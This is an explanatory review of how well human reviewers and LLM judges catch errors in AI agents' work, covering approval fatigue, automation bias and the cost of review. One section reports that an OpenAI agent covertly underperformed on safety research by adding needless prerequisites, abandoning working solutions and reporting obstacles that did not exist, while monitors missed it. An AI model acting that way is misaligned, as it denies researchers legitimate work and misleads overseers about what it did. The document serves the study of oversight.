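Models do much better when experiments can test their answers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 models the same research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the *TASTE* result, because designing experiments is a different task from grading proposals. But the two results raise the possibility that models do badly on *TASTE* partly because its answer key consists of human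 preferences, which may be wrong.

METR's code review study is little help with this comparison, because it set the maintainers against unit tests and not against an LLM judge.

The human graders' expertise also matters. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five ways of having a language model score open-ended answers, using five models and four sets of answers that experts had already graded. The simplest method, which gave the model a single rubric and asked for a score, beat the more complicated ones. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

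Because experts wrote the answer key, the study could have found that a model was better than non-experts, but not that it was better than experts. The study used answers rather than agent runs, but the result probably carries over to some extent. Human review is a useful safeguard only if the reviewer knows the subject. A temporary worker who has skimmed an airline's refund policy may well be a worse judge of a refund than a model with the full policy in its prompt.

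### A problem that staff noticed and monitors missed

In November 2026, OpenAI published the clearest example of people catching something automated graders missed, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent on safety research, added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them as misaligned.

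IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says the first complaints came on 20 August. One researcher's project had made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly after a switch to another model. Comparing the two models was enough to expose the problem, without finding a faulty step in a log. Someone who read only Astra's runs might have taken each obstacle for an ordinary technical problem.

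OpenAI then tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but the variable names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden rubric items on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

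OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see which ones accounted for the difference:

| Runs included | Gap in rubric items completed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for an intention to hold back would have explained only 0.3 points of the gap. Searching for ethical doubts would have explained most of it, but doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning records for safety requests in OpenAI's internal logs, while an explicit decision to help less without telling the user appeared in 0.25% of tasks. A reviewer sent every run containing a doubt would mostly read runs in which the model had made no such decision.

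An automated grader may have made the behaviour worse. OpenAI found that, in certain tests, one of the graders used in training scored covertly weak work somewhat higher than either an open refusal or a complete job. The company could not establish whether this caused the behaviour. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research.

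The case shows that people can notice problems that monitors were not built to find, but not how often they do. OpenAI's examples began with sessions that staff had found suspicious, so staff had caught all of them. The list would omit any sessions in which Astra did less and nobody noticed. *Counsel* has the reverse problem, because its sample begins with the judges' flags. A fair comparison would need a set of runs that neither human reviewers nor automated graders had selected. In OpenAI's case, staff raised the suspicion, but automatic scoring of matched tasks measured the effect. A reader could not detect a difference between 10% and 16% from a handful of runs.

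### Why LLM judges fail

Wang, Gu and colleagues looked for phone runs on which at least four of the five judge designs borrowed from earlier benchmarks gave the wrong verdict. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, of which 30 were successful runs that the judges had failed. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, of which 71 were failed runs that the judges had passed.

The two models' judges had different habits, but they made many of the same errors of the most dangerous kind. GPT-5-mini's judges consistently passed 18 failed runs, and Qwen's judges consistently passed 17 of the same 18, so having Qwen check GPT-5-mini's approvals would have caught almost none of these mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues consider the shared cases ambiguous, and some probably are, since the annotators disagreed fairly often. But the models may also share a weakness. Judges from both models often erred by accepting a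 screen that looked right without checking whether the answer on it was correct.

Long records cause a different kind of failure. In 12 of GPT-5-mini's 48 cases, the judge relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. Adding screenshots doesn't necessarily help, because on a fixed budget each one must then be less sharp. With GPT-5-mini, 16 fairly sharp screenshots gave 91.2% accuracy, while 192 very small ones gave 86.6% at about the same cost. A human reviewer can skim the whole run and enlarge the screen that matters, although people also have trouble with long logs.

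Other errors came from not knowing the application or the task well enough. In nine of GPT-5-mini's cases, the judge did not recognise what success looked like in that app. Qwen's judges overlooked a condition of the task in 27 cases, for example by accepting a car park that was not the nearest one. In a related pattern, the iPhone judge never disagreed with people about whether the agent had tapped the right thing, but disagreed on about 15% of the requirements about the content of a report or an answer. Jang and colleagues point out that these requirements also leave people the most room for interpretation. The medical judge's tendency to overstate harm may be another example, because deciding how dangerous a missing test is takes clinical experience.

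These studies found little sign that judges favour agents from their own model family. The *Counsel* judges were not significantly easier on agents from their own family. In the iPhone study, a Gemini judge passed GPT agents' runs an average of 3 points more often than the GPT judge did. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol ranked four Claude models above itself, but those runs had no human labels, so it may still have scored itself too generously. These tests involved checking actions against a task, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging which of two essays is better.

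In seven of GPT-5-mini's cases, the agent had changed something that no screenshot clearly showed. Reading the screenshots better would not solve this problem, and human reviewers who see only the screenshots face it too. Wang, Gu and colleagues point to newer judges that can operate the device and open the settings page to check.

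## Errors that human reviewers miss

The people who did better than LLM judges in these comparisons were mostly trained annotators with plenty of time. Most people who check agents are users who want a task done, such as issuing a refund or finishing a program, and they miss much more. In the experiments described below, users let through between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the wrong answers, software defects and unsafe actions that researchers showed them.

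### Why annotators have an easier job

Annotators have more time than users and a simpler goal. Those who labelled OSWorld-Pro spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, while participants in one experiment below took a median of 16 seconds to decide on an ordinary approval request. An annotator's only job is to find errors, whereas a user who finds one has more work to do.

Annotators often know in advance that a run contains errors. Everyone who labelled *LongRCA Bench* knew that every run had failed, but a user of a good agent may read dozens of sound steps before a bad one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a paper on airport baggage screening, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when targets appear in 2% of cases than when they appear in 50%. At the lower rate, people look at fewer objects and are less willing to report a target.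 If the same is true of trajectories, a reviewer who did well on a test set full of failures will do worse on live runs, and worse still as the agent improves.

None of the studies in this section gave annotators and users the same runs, so it is hard to say how much each of these differences matters.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its log lists every step with screenshots and summaries, and users can edit the plan, take over the browser or refuse an irreversible action.

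In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. One of the nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five of the ten to collect a website's tuna appetisers in a file. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts gave the wrong answer.

The most common fault in the aquarium task, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them went on to find the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but trusted it anyway. The participant whose pizza order went wrong had read in the log that the agent added three items to the basket, when the basket held two. These counts reflect the agent's weakness as well as the participants' performance,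 but the participants could have stepped in at any point.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was right.

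| Display | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The gap between 39% and 65% is six verdicts out of 23, and each display came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable or matched what they would have done. A flowchart of the kettle run would also look reasonable, because it would show a lookup, a policy check, a refund and a message in a sensible order, with no box for the question that the agent never asked.

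For the third study, 12 new participants compared the original log with an interface based on the specification. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two of which were wrong. They could use a browser and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large effects.

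| Measure | Original log | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Going by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two right answers with the original log and none with the new interface. The new interface made participants faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors, although the study had too few participants to rule out a real effect in either direction.

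The ticks may explain some of the added confidence. The researchers marked the requirements according to the agent's own account, so any that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Accuracy at work could also be lower than in the study, because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Checks that expose nothing

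People can also check work at length without finding out whether it is right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 participants write short Python functions with a coding agent. Each participant did six tasks, two in each of three conditions.

| Condition | The agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Breaks a less obvious requirement | Pass |
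| Visible defect | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that reveals the problem |

The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Unsurprisingly, participants readily identified the visible defects, since they could not move on until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues give no separate rate for these defects. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

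Few of them had simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt at a silent-defect task got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| A check whose result could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

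Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways. In one task, the agent's code had to total a gym member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not. In about half of the attempts, participants never ran a check of that kind, and in five more they saw a result that revealed the error but misread it.

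The 39% rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Knowledge and time both seem to matter. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

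Careful checking also leaves expert users less time for the work itself. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had 30 minutes to use an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent invented that information from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the model's accuracy was high but meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this flaw. Experts questioned the agent more and finished less of the task, so judging people by the amount of work they finished would have penalized the more careful users.

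### Shortcuts among developers

Professional developers have more experience than most participants in these experiments, but they also rely on rough signs that the work is sound. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The researchers relied on the developers' own accounts and did not observe them at work.

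The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work. They generally gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, and two of them described correcting a run in progress as inefficient and unreliable. Reviewing the result was difficult because they hadn't written the code, and after every correction they had to reread the code in case the agent had changed something else.

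To cope, they had adopted four shortcuts. Evidence from other studies suggests how each can fail:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. In Mao and colleagues' tests, agents often reached a sound analysis and then damaged correct work anyway.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed its checks.
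- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries for anything odd. This can't reveal a step that the agent left out.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One shipped a feature in a programming language that they hadn't known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two agents agreed, but LLM judges built on two different models wrongly passed 17 of the same failed phone runs.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary response to having more output than anyone can read. Developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Scientists who write code seem to read even less of it. In the survey reported in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of respondents described checking AI-written code by running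 it, and 19.4% by reading it.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can click "approve" so often that they no longer look closely, even though each small decision should be easier to judge than a finished run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files.

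Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but they may only want a different design.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner.

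Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on an artificial project and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Even so, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Requiring their approval as well as the automated check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

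People seem to do better when approvals are their main task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers acted as reviewers of an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one by one refused about 60% of those that went beyond the agent's task. People in both experiments saw several bad requests in a short time, while Anthropic's testers saw one among dozens. The higher refusal rates therefore fit the pattern from baggage screening, although the tasks and people also differed.

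Many approval prompts would be hard to judge even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Of the 16 people in the study behind *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

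Letting users write the rules in advance would spare them approval prompts but may protect them less. In an early sample of 94 participants in the permission-policy experiment, the group that wrote its own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved actions one by one (interval 10 to 40 points). The rule-writing group had only 16 people.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

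Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. In the kettle shop example, a reviewer would commit an error of commission by agreeing with an LLM judge that wrongly flagged the £38 as too much, and an error of omission by passing step 5 because the judge had not flagged it.

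Help from a model can raise people's average accuracy while doing little on the questions the model gets wrong, where they most need help. In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had right and by 5.3 points on questions it had wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance. Research reviewed in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) found that experts also show automation bias, and that training and instructions have not prevented it.

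Over time, people may lose the ability to check at all. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents, arguing that people who delegate a task stop gathering evidence and weighing alternatives themselves, lose track of the state of the work, and then have to intervene in the rare cases that demand the most knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make users check even less.

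The best evidence for the loss of skill comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies at clinics that introduced AI-assisted detection. Afterwards, doctors working without the AI found growths that can become cancerous in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. Gan and Gan's own model shows why an organisation might accept the loss. With the best automated checker, the simulated organisation caught 99.3% of errors but stopped practising, and it caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. With a weaker checker it kept practising, and caught 75.0% at that point. The simulated percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a workplace.

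Dedicated reviewers, unlike users, get a lot of practice at reading trajectories. But reviewers who no longer serve customers may gradually forget which odd requests are normal, and those who always start from an LLM judge's flags get little practice at finding errors without them.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing intervention. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these interventions reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did, but three of them failed when 373 participants used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The evidence is therefore mixed, and it may not carry over to long agent runs, which differ from single decisions. The OSWorld-Pro procedure applied the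 same principle when it was changed so that reviewers labelled each task before seeing the annotator's answers. A reviewer in the kettle shop could write down what the policy requires, such as "customer must say yes", before opening the log, and would then probably look for the customer's yes.

**Explicit assumptions and consequences.** Participants in the Microsoft studies liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors, but the third study found no increase in errors caught. Hossain and colleagues tested a different kind of help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a report from the raw invoice rows and then asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so only the earlier steps reveal the violation. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four screens.

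| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and the full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

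This is fairly direct evidence for showing reviewers the trajectory as well as the proposed action, since unsafe approvals were much less common with the log and instructions than with the action's details alone. The evidence for adding the sentence about consequences is much weaker, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 points from the plain log has an interval that runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The volunteers were unpaid, and the sentences were always accurate. In a separate test, the software that would produce the sentences detected 89.2% of violations, so a reviewer would sometimes see no sign of the problem. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both screens led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

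**Seeded errors.** Airports deal with rare threats by projecting images of guns and explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more frequent and gives screeners feedback, which they almost never get from real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a system in which screeners must take remedial training if their monthly score falls below a set standard. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining.

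Seeded errors measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which agreement between reviewers cannot do. Gan and Gan add that the test needs sound cases too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Planted errors measure only how well people find errors of that type, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. They may also have to appear often. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

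**Breaks, rotation and workload limits.** Mitchell and colleagues propose, but did not test, compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes oversight across shifts. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals fell over a session. This is consistent with the case for limiting consecutive approvals, but it doesn't show where to set the limit or whether a break restores attention. Checking is also more tiring than it looks. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the mental workload of people trying to understand code, and attributes this to the added work of managing the AI and comparing its output with their own understanding.

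A manager could watch for signs of fatigue, such as a reviewer's time per run falling while their approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any such measure can become a target. Reviewers who know the software times them can wait before they click.

Regulators in other fields set minimum amounts of practice. Gan and Gan cite American rules that require a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to it. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A comparable rule for trajectory reviewers might require them to handle some customer cases themselves and to read some runs without an LLM judge's flags, but nobody knows how much practice would be enough.

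**Separating the reviewer from the user.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent not benefit when its work goes through, and that employers drop targets that discourage careful checking. A better interface cannot make a reviewer independent in this way. A support worker in the kettle shop who has to close 100 tickets a day has a good reason not to check for a missing confirmation.

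## What review costs

Dedicated reviewers avoid some of the pressures that make ordinary users miss errors, but somebody has to pay for their time. For $N$ trajectories, the cost is roughly

$$C = N\,(k h w + a h_a w_a + d v) + F$$

Reading costs $khw$ per trajectory, because $k$ reviewers each spend $h$ hours at an hourly rate of $w$. If the reviewers disagree about a share $a$ of the trajectories, a senior colleague spends $h_a$ hours on each of those at rate $w_a$. The agent may also have to wait $d$ hours for a verdict, and each hour costs the business $v$. Writing the rubric and training the reviewers costs $F$, regardless of the number of trajectories.

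Suppose the kettle shop has two people read each of 1,000 completed runs, and each reader spends ten minutes per run at £15 an hour. The reading costs £5,000. If the two readers disagree about 150 runs and a supervisor on £30 an hour spends 15 minutes on each, that adds £1,125. Two days' training for six reviewers adds £1,440. The total is £7,565, or about £7.57 per run, to check refunds of around £38.

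Repeat reviews are easy to leave out of a budget. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of LLM judges on long desktop tasks, a vendor's annotators designed the tasks and recorded themselves doing them, and the vendor reviewed the recordings in several stages. The work was originally estimated at 1,960 hours but took 6,077.5, because calibration added rounds of review. Review alone took 2,677.5 hours, more than the estimate for the whole project. The 850 recordings averaged about 12 minutes and took 3.15 hours each to review.

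### Measured review times

Published times run from about ten minutes to 20 hours per trajectory. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an audit of industrial agents that invent information, reports the low end. The figure that other researchers cite most readily comes from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), in which four annotators with experience in software and log debugging labelled errors in 148 agent runs on SWE-bench and GAIA's general questions.

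| Study | What people did | Time per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Answers* | Looked for invented information, with a model's verdict attached | 8–12 minutes |
| *Counsel*, τ-bench | Checked errors that LLM judges had flagged | About 20 minutes |
| *Counsel*, DA-Code | The same | About 30 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | Named the responsible agent and step | 27.5 minutes on average (84.3 hours for 184 failed runs) |
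| Deshpande and colleagues, GAIA | Labelled errors at every step, then verified the labels four times | 110 minutes (30 + 4 × 20) |
| Deshpande and colleagues, SWE-bench | The same | 120 minutes (40 + 4 × 20) |
| *AgentHorizon* | Reviewed recordings in three stages | 3.15 hours |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, OSWorld-Pro | Answered four questions about every step | 5–20 hours per annotator (over 5,000 hours for 305 tasks) |

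*Counsel* cites TRAIL as finding that annotators need about two hours for a SWE-bench run. In TRAIL's breakdown, one annotator needed 40 minutes, and machine learning researchers spent the other 80 on four rounds of verification. A company that plans to have one person label each run should therefore budget 40 minutes per run. The extra rounds changed only about 5% of the labels on the 63 runs for which TRAIL reports revisions, or roughly one label per run. Eighty minutes is a long time to spend correcting one label, unless the label concerns a serious error such as a payment to the wrong account.

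Even in 40 minutes, reviewers probably skimmed much of the record. The average SWE-bench record in TRAIL runs to about 617,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is perhaps 400,000 words, which would take more than 24 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Nobody needs to read every word, since much of the text is formatting and such records often repeat the earlier conversation at each step. But a statement that a person reviewed the full trajectory can't mean that they read all of it.

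### Why the times differ so much

Run length explains part of the spread in review time. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, the median run in Who&When has 10 steps for the automatically generated systems and 32.5 for the hand-built one. The desktop runs in OSWorld-Pro average 55.1 steps. In TRAIL, however, the SWE-bench runs have about four times as many steps as the GAIA runs but took only a third longer to label.

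The number of questions matters more, because naming the one step that caused a failure takes much less work than answering four questions about every step. Reviewing OSWorld-Pro's roughly 16,800 steps took over 5,000 hours, or about 18 minutes per step, compared with one to four minutes for the first labelling in TRAIL. The OSWorld-Pro figure presumably includes the second reviewer's blind pass. Reviewers also had to write a comment on each step they disputed, and a task went back for rework if the two reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of its steps. Some of the time must also have gone into correcting the lists of subgoals. Eighteen minutes per step still seems very slow, and the paper doesn't break down the hours.

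Reviewers who check outside sources take longer as well. When an agent in Who&When had searched the web, annotators visited each site in its browser history to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. TRAIL's annotators checked nothing beyond the trace, and Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that checking outside sources would add to their times. A reviewer who looks up the payment provider's record for every refund would probably take longer than TRAIL's annotators did.

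The 27.5-minute average for Who&When also leaves out many of the slowest cases, because Zhang and colleagues ran the hand-built system on only 30 GAIA questions. Its long logs were too complex to annotate in bulk. The 20 to 30 minutes for *Counsel* covers only checking alarms, so a reviewer who also has to look for errors the judges missed would need more time.

*OSReward* (2026), a test of models that grade computer-using agents, used an automatic filter to remove runs with frozen screens, network failures or blocked websites before anyone read them. Three annotators then labelled each remaining run, and others settled the disagreements and rechecked the hard cases. This work took roughly 800 hours in total. The filter makes sense for a benchmark, but in a live service someone would still need to read a run that froze after moving money.

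### The price of an LLM judge

Wages vary even more than most of the review times. Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 per trace, or $19 to $25 an hour if that covered only the 30 to 40 minutes of labelling. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, paid trained annotators 50 RMB an hour, or roughly $7. METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled work on training AI models, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The comparisons below use $20 an hour for an ordinary trained annotator as an illustration.

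At that rate, 5,000 hours of labelling for OSWorld-Pro would cost $100,000. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could label the same 305 runs for $9.53 to $249.60, depending on the model and how much it reasons. The macro-F1 column shows the average of the scores for the four questions about each step.

| Who labels the 305 runs | Total cost | Cost per run | Step labels (average macro-F1) | Subgoals with the right final status |
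|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, at $20 an hour | $100,000 | $328 | 95.4 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum reasoning | $249.60 | $0.82 | 82.0 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, maximum reasoning | $155.04 | $0.51 | 80.9 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, maximum reasoning | $15.45 | $0.05 | 75.7 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | $9.53 | $0.03 | 71.0 | 84.3% |

Sol, the most expensive judge, costs about 1/400 as much as the human annotators. The true gap may be smaller, because 80% of the annotators came from India and Nigeria and the paper doesn't report their pay. But even at $5 an hour, they would cost $25,000, about 100 times as much as Sol. Human review would cost far more at any plausible wage, so it has to be justified by what people catch.

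The judge's $250 bill is also incomplete, because it covers one pass at public prices and leaves out the time the researchers spent trying tens of versions of the prompt. More importantly, without the human labels nobody could have known that Sol finds only about one in five infeasible steps. A company that buys a judge still needs some human labels to find out where it fails, though it can spread the cost of those labels over many later runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later scored 14 agents with Sol. If those runs were about as long as the labelled ones, the judge cost around $3,500, and human reviewers would have cost around $1.4 million.

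Having a model read every trajectory can also be too expensive. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read and annotate whole trajectories, one instance per run, and had completed only 96 records when they reached their budget limit.

Having a model draft the labels saves a careful reviewer most of the typing, but the reviewer still has to read the run. In Huang and colleagues' tool, a model labels a run in three to five seconds for a fraction of a cent, and a person makes the final decision. *Failure as a Process* had more than 63,000 steps to review. At the pace of TRAIL's SWE-bench annotators, about 49 steps an hour, one person would need nearly 1,300 hours to read them, which would cost about $26,000 at the illustrative wage. Claude's drafts presumably made the paper's two annotators faster, but both still reviewed the complete trajectories.

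Teams also have to pay for labelling again when the agent changes. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, argue that labelled runs go out of date because each new model makes different mistakes. They avoid human labelling by building escape-room puzzles out of small tasks with known answers, so that a program can mark every step. They labelled 5,200 runs this way. This works well for comparing error detectors, but it doesn't help the kettle shop, because nobody can write down in advance the right reply to everything a customer might type.

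### How many runs to read

A company that can't afford to read everything can read a random sample, and the size it needs depends on how rare the failures are. Let $p$ be the share of runs that contain a serious failure and $s$ the reviewer's sensitivity. A randomly chosen run then has a probability $ps$ of containing a failure that the reviewer catches. The probability of catching nothing in $n$ runs is $(1-ps)^n$. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, the team needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

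$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-ps)}$$

rounded up to a whole run. For small $ps$ this is close to $3/(ps)$, which is easy to work out in one's head. The table assumes 30 minutes per run.

| Failure rate | Reviewer sensitivity | Runs to read | Hours | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 | 29.5 | $590 |
| 5% | 50% | 119 | 59.5 | $1,190 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 149.5 | $2,990 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 299 | $5,980 |
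| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 1,497.5 | $29,950 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 | 2,995 | $59,900 |

A reviewer who caught every failure would need about four weeks to find one that occurs in one of every hundred runs. A reviewer who caught half would need almost eight weeks, and many users in the earlier experiments caught less than half. At a sensitivity of 39%, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding study, the sample would rise to 767 runs.

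Teams often use the formula in reverse. They read 300 runs, find no failures and report a failure rate below 1%. If reviewers catch half of the failures, the same result supports only a rate below 2%. Reporting the sample size without the reviewers' sensitivity therefore overstates what the review has shown.

Finding one failure also takes much less review than measuring how often failures happen. In 299 runs with a 1% failure rate, a perfect reviewer would expect to find about three failures, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 runs, or 760 hours of review.

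The formula also leaves out false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly flags one sound run in 20, a sample of 299 produces about 15 false alarms and three real failures, so the senior person spends most of their adjudication time on sound runs.

### What a second reviewer adds

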